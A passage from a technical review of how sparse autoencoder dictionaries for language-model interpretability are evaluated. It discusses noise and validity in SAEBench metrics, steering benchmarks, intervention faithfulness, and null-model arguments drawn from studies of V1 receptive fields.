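Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier work was the basis for SCR, disputed what the harmful-intent test had shown. He argued that it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false even with a perfect dictionary, in which case sparse probes might not generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought a fairer test would let people read the latents' descriptions and decide which latents a classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better, and that a close second place would have been acceptable, but not a large gap.

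Another participant in the discussion objected that the test starts from a human concept. The model might have its own concept, "schmarmful", that nearly coincides with harmfulness as the dataset defines it. A latent for "schmarmful" would do worse than a probe trained on the dataset's labels, even though it would be the right latent for understanding the model. The participant suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as refusals.

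Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. The distinction is sensible, since nobody can train an ordinary probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

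Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. It often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. Using a vote among three language models, the team estimated that 25% of the labels were wrong. The latent was right more often than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but any classifier that follows the labels less closely has an advantage there, because being right about a mislabelled sentence means disagreeing with its label. When the team used corrected labels to score both methods on all the sentences, they were about equally accurate. The team could also find the labelling errors with logistic regression once they thought to look for them.

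A dictionary that loses to a labelled probe can still help researchers discover concepts that nobody has labelled. Its failures on known concepts still matter, because researchers can check its coverage only on those concepts. If the dictionary has no usable latent for harmful intent, it is hard to be confident that it has one for an equally complicated danger that nobody has named. Discovery doesn't require such reliable coverage, because one informative latent can suggest a hypothesis that researchers then test by other means.

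Marks also pointed out that the original version of SCR had an advantage over ordinary probes. A person who knew that gender was the problem could recognise the gender latents from their descriptions, without texts labelled by gender. SAEBench automates the choice using a probe trained on gender labels, so it doesn't test this advantage. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which made Marks less confident that SCR would succeed on harder problems.

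### Auditing the tests themselves

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin examined six of the SAEBench evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks instead of the original five datasets.

He first measured noise by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. These are the results for a dictionary of about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection:

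| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
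| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, success in changing the chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 95% level. If $s$ is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the threshold is 2.78 times $\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $3.93\,s$. TPP's standard setting, which removes 10 latents, gave an average score of 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. At that setting, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, which is more than the average score, to be significantly different with one run each. Three other public SAEs,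 including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, showed a broadly similar pattern.

#### Scores during training

Chanin next followed four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Most measures improved. TPP improved for all four SAEs when 10 or fewer latents were removed, but declined for all four when 50 or more were removed. SCR, at its standard setting of 10 latents, declined for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

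He treats a decline as a sign that the measure is faulty. He is probably right, but training reduces a loss that can favour merged or absorbed features, so a dictionary could improve at reconstruction while separating concepts less cleanly. Only a comparison with known features can show whether the measure is faulty or the features have become worse.

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants: four basic statistics such as explained variance, the 113-task probe with one and with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. SCR and TPP at their standard settings each picked a different winner for every random start. With four variants, either measure would do this by chance 38% of the time, so the result illustrates the noise but isn't separate evidence for it. The variants may also be almost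 equally good, in which case failing to rank them isn't a flaw in a measure. Either way, a small improvement reported from one training run may be due to luck.

#### Comparison with planted features

For the comparison with known features, Chanin used the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and built artificial versions of the tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and the MCC, which measures how closely the decoder directions match the planted ones:

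| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.48, 0.68, 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, features probably too rare to have a latent | 1, 4, 16 | 0.01, 0.23, 0.19 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, with a correlation of up to 0.87. It is less useful for comparing good dictionaries, because scores reach their maximum too early. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also predicted less well whether latents fired at the right times. For single features and 16 latents, its correlation with the F1 score for firing was −0.22. The classifier learns its own threshold for each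 latent, so a latent that fires weakly on the wrong inputs needn't lower the score.

TPP at its standard setting had essentially no relation to the MCC. Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, with exactly the right directions and activities. Its score at SCR's standard setting was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR had otherwise looked acceptable at that setting. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so removing ten also removes information that the classifier needs. This would be consistent with the negative correlations found when SCR removes hundreds of latents.

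Chanin recommends abandoning both SCR and TPP. His synthetic results support this better than the training curves do, although they come from one family of artificial data. SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of that data, with only five trained SAEs for each variant. Matryoshka's lead on SCR and TPP is therefore weak evidence that it separates concepts better, but its lead on the other three measures doesn't depend on either task.

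### Picking the best of many latents

Sparse probing begins with a search through the whole dictionary, and a large enough dictionary will contain a latent that correlates with almost any label. Some of these correlations arise by chance. Given ten positive and ten negative texts, a latent that fires at random on half of all texts has a one in $2^{20}$ chance, or about one in a million, of firing on all the positives and none of the negatives. A dictionary with a million such latents would contain, on average, one that does so. Testing that latent on new texts would quickly show that the correlation was due to chance.

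They would not detect a latent that tracks some other difference between the two sets of texts. Any two collections differ in length, punctuation, period and subject, and a larger dictionary has latents for more of these differences. Suppose that, for some label, the latents' true AUCs follow a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical latent would be useless for predicting the label, but the best of 16,000 would have an AUC of about 0.70, and the best of a million about 0.74. Testing on more text from the same collections would give similar figures, because the correlations are real.

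Kantamneni and colleagues found several such latents when they looked for the best one for each task. A latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782. Another separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human texts did.

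Chanin's controls show how much selection can achieve without a learned dictionary. For a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, sparse probing with five latents had an accuracy of 0.858. After he replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and matched its sparsity, the best five latents still reached 0.744, so a score of 0.75 here would be barely better than random directions. When he instead kept the encoder and shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, accuracy barely changed, at 0.857. Sparse probing never uses the decoder, so it can't detect that every latent adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. SCR and TPP both fell to about zero after the shuffle, so they do detect this fault, despite their other problems.

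A high sparse-probing score on new text, well above what random directions achieve, shows that a few latents carry enough information to recognise the label in text of that kind. If the score stays high when the language, source or style changes, the latents are less likely to be tracking a quirk of the dataset. Choosing latents from their descriptions before looking at the labels would remove most of the selection effect, but it would also give low scores to good latents with bad descriptions. Even then, the language model may not use the variable that the latents track, just as the network trained on arithmetic expressions did not use a latent that matched its count perfectly.

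## Changing a feature and checking what the network does

Researchers test whether a network uses the variable that a latent tracks by changing the latent's activity while the network is running and observing the output. Intervention faithfulness is the degree to which the output changes as the latent's interpretation predicts.

### Prediction and use

Suppose a concept is either present ($z=1$) or absent ($z=0$), and a layer stores it twice, so the activation is $(z,z)$. The rest of the network reads only the first entry, so the output is $z$. One latent reads and writes the second entry. It fires exactly when the concept is present, so it would score very well on sparse probing and automated interpretability. But deleting it changes the activation from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and the output is still 1. A latent for the first entry predicts the concept equally well, and deleting it changes the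 output from 1 to 0. The two latents always have the same activity, so observing them can't show which one affects the output.

A direction can also change the output even though the network doesn't normally use it. Suppose the activation is $(z,0)$ on every real input and the rest of the network adds the two entries. The second entry never varies, so it carries no information, but adding 3 to it raises the output by 3.

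These two problems can occur together. Let the activation be $(z,z,0)$ and the output the sum of the first and third entries. A latent that reads and writes along $(0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has activity $z/\sqrt{2}$, so it predicts the concept perfectly. Deleting it when the concept is present ($z=1$) subtracts $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and leaves $(1,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, so the output falls from 1 to $\tfrac12$. The latent therefore passes both tests, although the network normally gets its output entirely from the first entry, which the latent neither reads nor writes. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that edits can exploit dormant pathways like the third entry here. One warning sign is that the edit changes the third entry to $-\tfrac12$, when it is always 0 on real inputs.

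### Loss recovered

The broadest intervention replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If $L$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with reconstructions, and $L_{\text{abl}}$ the loss when a constant replaces the activations, the loss recovered is

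$$\frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L}.$$

Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and rises to 5.0 when the average activation replaces them. The SAE then recovers 90% of the loss. If the researcher uses zeros instead of the average and the loss rises to 13, the same SAE recovers 98%. Scores are therefore comparable only if researchers use the same constant to calculate them. Even at 98%, the damage can be noticeable, because a rise of 0.2 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 18% on a typical prediction.

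Unlike explained variance, this measure ignores errors that don't affect the output. But it still tests only the sum of the latents' contributions, so two dictionaries with the same reconstructions always get the same score. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, both dictionaries would recover all the loss.

### Editing a sentence's names

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested latents on a well-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found which attention heads do this and which three variables they use: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

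Makelov and colleagues used these variables to build a supervised dictionary, which has one direction for each value of each variable. The direction for Mary as the name that appears once is

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mid \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}],$$

the average activation on sentences with that value minus the average on all the sentences. To change Mary to Mike, they subtracted $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ from an activation and added $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mike}}$. They compared the result with a reference edit, which runs the model on the same sentence with Mike in Mary's place and copies over the real activation. In the preprint, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), the supervised edits led to the same next word as the reference edits more than 80% of the time in every part of the circuit. Simple directions can therefore control this task, so an SAE that can't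 do so has missed something.

An SAE may use several latents for the same name, such as different latents for "Mary" in different contexts. For each edit, Makelov and colleagues therefore chose whichever latents brought the activation closest to the reference, but they usually allowed only two changes, such as removing one latent and adding another.

This freedom creates a loophole. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order could replace the entire activation by swapping two latents, even though it had separated nothing. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of latent $i$ is

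$$w_i = \frac{f_i\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{b}_d)}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{b}_d\rVert^2},$$

and the weights of all the active latents add up to 1. To turn a red circle blue, a dictionary with separate colours and shapes removes the "red" latent, whose weight is 0.5. A dictionary of combinations removes the "red circle" latent, whose weight is 1. Both edits produce a perfect blue circle, so the network's behaviour can't distinguish the dictionaries, but the weights can.

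Standard SAEs edited the names and their order much less accurately than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, the TopK SAE and the gated SAE, came close to it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed the gated SAE to separate the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire. This is encouraging, but the successful SAEs had an unusual advantage. Makelov and colleagues trained them only on sentences from this task and set the TopK SAEs to use three latents at a time, the same as the number of variables. In a related paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (2024), Makelov also used a quick heuristic to choose SAEs that would be good for editing.

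SAEs trained on general text, which an auditor would be more likely to use, did much worse. In the preprint, it often took 32 or more changes to have a clear effect, and some of these edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs did only about as well as SAEs trained on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random values. All of them used the standard design, and Makelov and colleagues had not tuned them thoroughly, so a better design or more tuning might improve the results.

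The preprint also reports a case in which an SAE missed a variable that the network used. One attention head's activations contained both names, and deleting either changed the model's preference between them by about the same amount, so both were about equally important to the output. But the SAEs learned many latents for the names that appear once, whose directions were slightly longer, and few for the repeated names. When Makelov and colleagues artificially shortened the longer directions, latents for the repeated names appeared. Training had favoured the variable that accounted for more of the activation.

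Loss recovered may still be useful for making a first selection of SAEs. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a follow-up post on the same experiments, reports that loss recovered and sparsity correlated significantly with how well an SAE's latents worked for editing.

### Changing one fact about an entity

RAVEL, part of SAEBench, tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, a language model may have learned that Paris is in France and that its people speak French. To change only the country, a researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, records the activities of the latents that supposedly represent the country, and substitutes them into a run on a sentence about Paris. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

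The overall score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the chosen attribute and one for leaving the others alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so its overall score is 0.5. Replacing Paris's whole activation with Tokyo's also scores about 0.5, because it changes the other attributes too. Chanin measured an overall score of 0.706 for a Gemma Scope dictionary, which should therefore be compared with 0.5, not 0. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries score about as well as trained ones, which makes that result even less impressive.

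*RAVEL* (2024) compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of Distributed Alignment Search, which uses labelled examples to look for directions whose replacement has the desired effect. Because this method optimises the intervention directly, it can find directions that an SAE missed, but it may also find dormant pathways.

RAVEL can also penalise a correct latent. If later layers compute the continent from the country, a perfect edit that changes Paris's country to an Asian one will also change the model's answer for its continent to Asia. RAVEL counts this as a failure to isolate the country, even though the edit changed exactly the variable it was meant to change.

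### Steering and simple baselines

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model generates text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 concepts, taken from published descriptions of SAE latents, at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

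They also tested how well each method detected the concept in text:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept in labelled text | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

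Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled text for detecting a concept and steering the model. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

The table shows that a method can be good at detecting a concept but poor at steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. When Wu and colleagues used labelled text to choose a better SAE latent for each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, so the task was fairly easy on this text.

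Prompting's large lead is little evidence of whether a dictionary is right, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference in means is a more relevant comparison because, like SAE steering, it adds one direction to the same activations. It scored higher than the SAEs, so better steering directions existed for many of these concepts. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions account for at least part of the SAEs' low score. If a latent's description is wrong, steering with it towards the described concept will fail even if the latent is a true feature.

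#### Choosing latents by their effects

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many latents describe the input without directly controlling the output. For each latent, they used the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The latent's input score is the share of its strongest firings that fall on these tokens. They calculated its output score by increasing the latent's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how likely the best-ranked of the 20 tokens became. Few latents scored highly on both. High input scores were common in early layers, and high output scores were common in late ones.

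Arad and colleagues describe a latent in an early layer that fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When they turned it up strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly. A latent in a late layer that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up by the right amount produced coherent sentences about hair.

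The "primary" latent is useless for making a model write about the word "primary", but its effect fits its interpretation well. If later layers use the latent as a signal that the current word is "primary", "school" is a sensible next word. Poor steering therefore doesn't always mean poor intervention faithfulness, because the effect we should expect depends on what the latent is supposed to represent.

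On the AxBench tasks for Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues removed latents with an output score below 0.1. The rest averaged steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, close to the 0.602 and 0.580 that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with less compute. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores in *AxBench*, but their own scores without the filter were 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering improved them by 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents steer badly, while LoRA's average covers all 500.

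In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions instead. They matched latents with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA on several forums but was still worse than prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference. Latents chosen only for predicting a tag usually also made the model write about it.

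This result doesn't necessarily contradict the *AxBench* finding that better detection did not improve steering, because the two studies selected latents differently. Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the clearest matches from about 131,000 latents and many tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each match, and their simple, popular tags made prompting work better too. Their study is good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels suggest, but it doesn't show that most do.

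Part of the remaining difficulty may be that several latents share one concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering. Latents whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, and the paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection.

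### How strong a change to make

Two interventions may have different effects only because one is a larger change. For example, a standard SAE tends to underestimate how active its latents are. If it represents a feature at 80% of its true strength, deleting the latent leaves a fifth of the feature behind, so the latent looks less important than it would in an SAE without this bias.

Making the changes equally large can make edits that had the same effect on the output have different effects. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two entries, one edit adds $(1,0)$ and another adds $(1,\sqrt{3})$. Both raise the output by 1, but the second is twice as long. If a researcher halves the second edit to match the first one's length, it raises the output by only 0.5. The researcher could instead scale the edits until they change the output equally, but then their agreement on the output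 would be a result of the scaling, not a finding.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by keeping the dictionary and a group of 6 or 12 latents fixed and varying only how active the latents were. Most of their sentences had a singular or plural subject, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". They replaced the chosen latents' activities with those from a sentence with the other kind of subject and checked whether the model's answer switched. They did this with both the activities from the SAE's own encoder and recalculated activities, which used no additional latents and reconstructed the activations at least as well.

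The encoder's activities switched Llama-3.1-8B's answer 175 times in a test on 304 new inputs. Zhang and colleagues then tested recalculated edits. When scaled to the same total length, these edits missed 11 of the switches and produced one elsewhere. When scaled to change the model's predicted probabilities by the same overall amount, they led to the same decision as the encoder's activities on every input. Neither scaling method was always better, and on 24 inputs that required a choice between "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each word gave the closest agreement.

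Zhang and colleagues also constructed activities whose edits had the same length as the encoder's at every word but pointed in a different direction. They could then match the change in probabilities on 478 inputs to Gemma-2-9B. Before matching, only one of the two edits switched the answer on 77 of these inputs. After matching, this happened on 8. So the effect of changing the same group of latents in the same dictionary depended on how the activities were calculated, even though the edits were equally long and the reconstructions at least as good. They caution that matching the probabilities uses the outputs under study, and that agreement with the encoder doesn't show that either edit is faithful.

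### Backups and unnatural activations

A network may use a latent even if changing that latent has no effect on the output. Suppose the activation is again $(z,z)$, but the output is now the larger of the two entries. Deleting the latent for either entry changes nothing, because the output still equals the other entry. Deleting both changes the output from 1 to 0. Real networks have such backups too. In the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, some attention heads copy the right name when a researcher disables the heads that normally do so. Makelov and colleagues edited whole groups of heads at once, partly to get a clearer effect. Researchers can also delete groups of latents, but they have to know which latents belong together, and a backup may be in a later layer that their dictionary doesn't cover.

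A large effect can also be misleading, because strong edits produce activations the network has never had to process. In *AxBench*, stronger steering consistently made models worse at following instructions, whatever the method. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage". Raising a latent far above any value it reaches on real text may make a model write about baseball, even if the latent contributes little when a real user mentions baseball. Copying a latent's activity from another real input, as RAVEL does, keeps that activity within its normal range, although its combination with the other latents may still be unusual. Repeating the edit with random directions of the same size also helps, because if the original effect came from general damage, the random edits would produce similar changes.

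### Which claims need an intervention

No change to the network is needed to test whether a dictionary compresses activations, whether its latents are intelligible or whether a layer contains certain information. A monitor that raises an alarm when a latent fires also only needs to predict accurately, including on new kinds of text. An intervention is needed to show that the network uses a feature, that a feature caused a particular answer or that deleting a latent will remove a behaviour. A successful edit is much more convincing if it is small, resembles changes that occur on real inputs and leaves unrelated behaviour alone.

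For most of the history of image dictionaries, physiologists could not run comparable tests on V1, because an electrode stimulates many cells near its tip, whatever they respond to. In 2019, Marshel and colleagues and, separately, Carrillo-Reid and colleagues used light to activate individually chosen V1 cells in mice and changed how the animals behaved in visual tasks. In Marshel and colleagues' experiments, activating cells that preferred one orientation could make trained mice respond as if they had seen that orientation. The activity also spread to other cells with the same preference, so the effect did not come from the stimulated cells alone.

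By then, Olshausen and Field's dictionary was more than twenty years old, and researchers had judged it and its successors almost entirely by observation. Observation was enough for Olshausen and Field's claim, which concerned the shapes of receptive fields. To show that the brain uses the learned elements, researchers would have to match an element to particular cells, activate those cells, and check whether the animal responds as if it had seen the element's pattern.

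## Why plausible features pass: null models for V1 filters and for activation dictionaries

An element can look right for reasons that have nothing to do with what a brain or a network uses. The earlier examples, such as the dictionary with a latent for every combination of colour and shape, were invented or came from small networks, so they don't show how often wrong dictionaries pass in practice. Researchers can estimate this with a null model, a comparison system from which they have removed the structure a test should detect. If the null model scores about as well as the real system, a good score is weak evidence for that structure.

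### The argument

The argument for distrusting plausible features has four steps:

1. A criterion tests for a particular property, such as a Gabor-like shape or a firing pattern that fits a short description.
2. Structure in the input and a generic learning method are enough to produce this property.
3. The property therefore appears about as often when a stronger claim is false as when it is true. The stronger claim might be that V1 minimises a particular objective, or that a language model uses a particular feature.
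4. Finding the property should therefore change our confidence in the stronger claim very little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of dictionaries made of true features pass a test, and so do 85% of dictionaries made of something else. Someone who is 50% confident in a dictionary and then sees it pass should now have a confidence of

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.5}{0.95\times 0.5+0.85\times 0.5}\approx 0.53 .$$

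A pass would raise someone's confidence that the dictionary is right from 90% to only 91%. A failure would be more informative, lowering it from 50% to 25%. Raising it from 50% to 90% through passes alone would take twenty independent tests of this quality, and tests of the same dictionary are rarely independent, because the same structure in the input can help it pass all of them. If only 5% of wrong dictionaries passed, a single pass would raise confidence from 50% to 95%.

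People usually develop a test on dictionaries they believe are right, which gives them some idea how often good dictionaries pass but, without a null model, little idea how often bad ones do.

The argument doesn't show that any dictionary is wrong, since 53% is still higher than 50%. It also depends on the testable claim that generic methods produce the property.

### Five ways to learn Gabor-like filters

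In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand and colleagues trained five kinds of model on whitened patches from ten outdoor photographs: sparse coding, ICA, a restricted Boltzmann machine, a sparse autoencoder and K-means clustering. K-means assigns each patch to a single group and uses the average of each group as an element, so it doesn't treat an image as a sum of elements.

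All five methods learned localized, bandpass filters over a wide range of settings. At their best settings, all five roughly matched macaque cells in spatial frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length and aspect ratio. But none matched the cells' preferred spatial frequencies or produced the blob-like fields that Ringach had found missing from ICA and sparse coding. Saxe and colleagues concluded that no single algorithm was decisively better.

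The five methods succeed and fail in the same places, which suggests that the photographs and the whitening account for much of the filters' form. If each method's theory had determined its filters, we would expect those places to differ.

The success of all five methods is limited evidence for the null-model argument. Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and reported the settings that best fitted the cortical data. To check for overfitting, they also chose each method's settings using one sense (vision, hearing or touch) and tested them on the other two. The fits got slightly worse, but the same properties matched. A bigger problem is that they picked these methods partly because earlier work had already obtained Gabor-like filters from them, so the five are not a fair sample of wrong theories. Principal component analysis, for example, fails the test.

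All five methods also produce sparse representations of some kind, so their agreement makes it hard to choose between versions of sparse coding but doesn't count against sparseness in general. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs also commonly learn Gabor-like filters in their first layer, although their training objective usually has no term for reconstructing the image or keeping the code sparse.

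### Why the methods agree

*Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* offers an explanation. In Hebbian learning, a connection gets stronger when its input and the neuron's output are active together. For a neuron with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and input $\mathbf{x}$, the rule is

$$\Delta\mathbf{w}\propto \mathbf{x}\,f(y),\qquad y=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x},$$

where $f$ is a fixed function and the weights keep a constant overall length.

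If $f(y)=y$, the average change is $C\mathbf{w}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the input, and the weights move towards the direction of greatest variance, as in principal component analysis. Whitening makes the variance the same in every direction, so $C$ becomes the identity matrix. The average change then points along $\mathbf{w}$, so the rule doesn't move the weights towards any particular filter.

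With a nonlinear $f$, the rule does favour some filters over others. If $f(y)=y^3$, the average change raises the average of $y^4$. Suppose one filter always responds with $+1$ or $-1$, while a second is silent 96% of the time and otherwise responds with $+5$ or $-5$. Both have a variance of 1, but the average of $y^4$ is 1 for the first and 25 for the second, so the rule favours the second. Small oriented filters applied to photographs behave like the second filter, because they respond weakly to smooth areas and strongly to an edge at the right place and angle.

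According to the paper, sparse coding, ICA and several models of how synapses change are all versions of this rule. With natural images, the shapes of the receptive fields depended strongly on the images and the preprocessing, but only modestly on the choice of $f$. This is good evidence that a generic method is enough.

The Gabor filters reflect structure in natural images that goes beyond correlations between pairs of pixels. If someone replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations, whitening would leave every direction with exactly the same distribution, and no choice of $f$ would favour a Gabor function. Because receptive fields in V1 resemble the filters, it is reasonable to conclude that they reflect this structure too, but the resemblance gives very little support to the claim that V1 minimises Olshausen and Field's objective in particular.

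### Harder tests for a theory of V1

A more demanding test doesn't help if rival theories also pass it. Tanaka and colleagues fitted kittens with goggles that let through almost only one orientation, and the kittens' visual cortex developed far more cells than usual that preferred it. Hunt and colleagues tested sparse coding against results of this kind. Saxe and colleagues simulated the goggles by removing the other orientations from photographs, then trained all five methods on a mixture of normal and altered patches. Every method learned a disproportionate number of filters for the goggle orientation. The kitten result is evidence that experience shapes receptive fields, but it can't single out sparse coding, because almost any method that learns from its input should produce the same shift.

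Vision with two eyes provides a test that can reject plausible filters. An object nearer or farther than the point a person is looking at falls on slightly different places in the two eyes, a difference called disparity. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* (Hunter and Hibbard, 2016) describes the results of applying ICA to pairs of photographs taken from two viewpoints. The filters again looked like Gabor functions, now in matched pairs, one for each eye. But their preferred disparities fell only at whole and half multiples of the filter's wavelength, a restriction that physiologists have not found in mammals. These filters would have passed a test based only on shape. Disparity is a better test because generic learning from natural images doesn't automatically produce the disparity preferences found in mammals.

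### Which V1 cells get recorded

The comparison can also be misleading if the recorded cells are unrepresentative. In 2005, Olshausen and Field argued that standard methods give a biased sample of V1. An electrode picks up large neurons more easily than small ones, and experimenters tend to keep cells that fire often and respond clearly to their stimuli. If those stimuli are bars and gratings, the sample will over-represent cells that respond well to them.

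Suppose half of all V1 cells have Gabor-like receptive fields, and an experimenter keeps 90% of these but only 30% of the others. Then 75% of the cells in the published sample will be Gabor-like. A model in which 75% of the units are Gabor-like will match the recordings but be wrong about V1, while a model with the correct share of 50% will appear to fail. The shortage of blob-like receptive fields in early recordings, which Bornschein and colleagues attributed to the search stimuli, may be a real example of this bias.

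Adding more theories can reveal the problem of rival learning methods, but it can't reveal recording bias. For that, physiologists have to find the missing cells. This bias doesn't arise for neurons in language models, but a similar one does when researchers evaluate only latents that fire often enough to supply test excerpts, as Tian and colleagues did in their sensitivity study.

### Language models with random weights

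To build a null model for an activation dictionary, researchers can remove what the language model has learned or what the dictionary has learned. Heap and colleagues did the former, using Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions:

- In one version, Gaussian noise replaced every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original matrix.
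- Another version used the same noise but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the matching weights at the output.
- The "step 0" version used the model's actual starting weights, from before any training.

They also ran a control that should fail. They gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so its inputs contained no information about which tokens were in the text.

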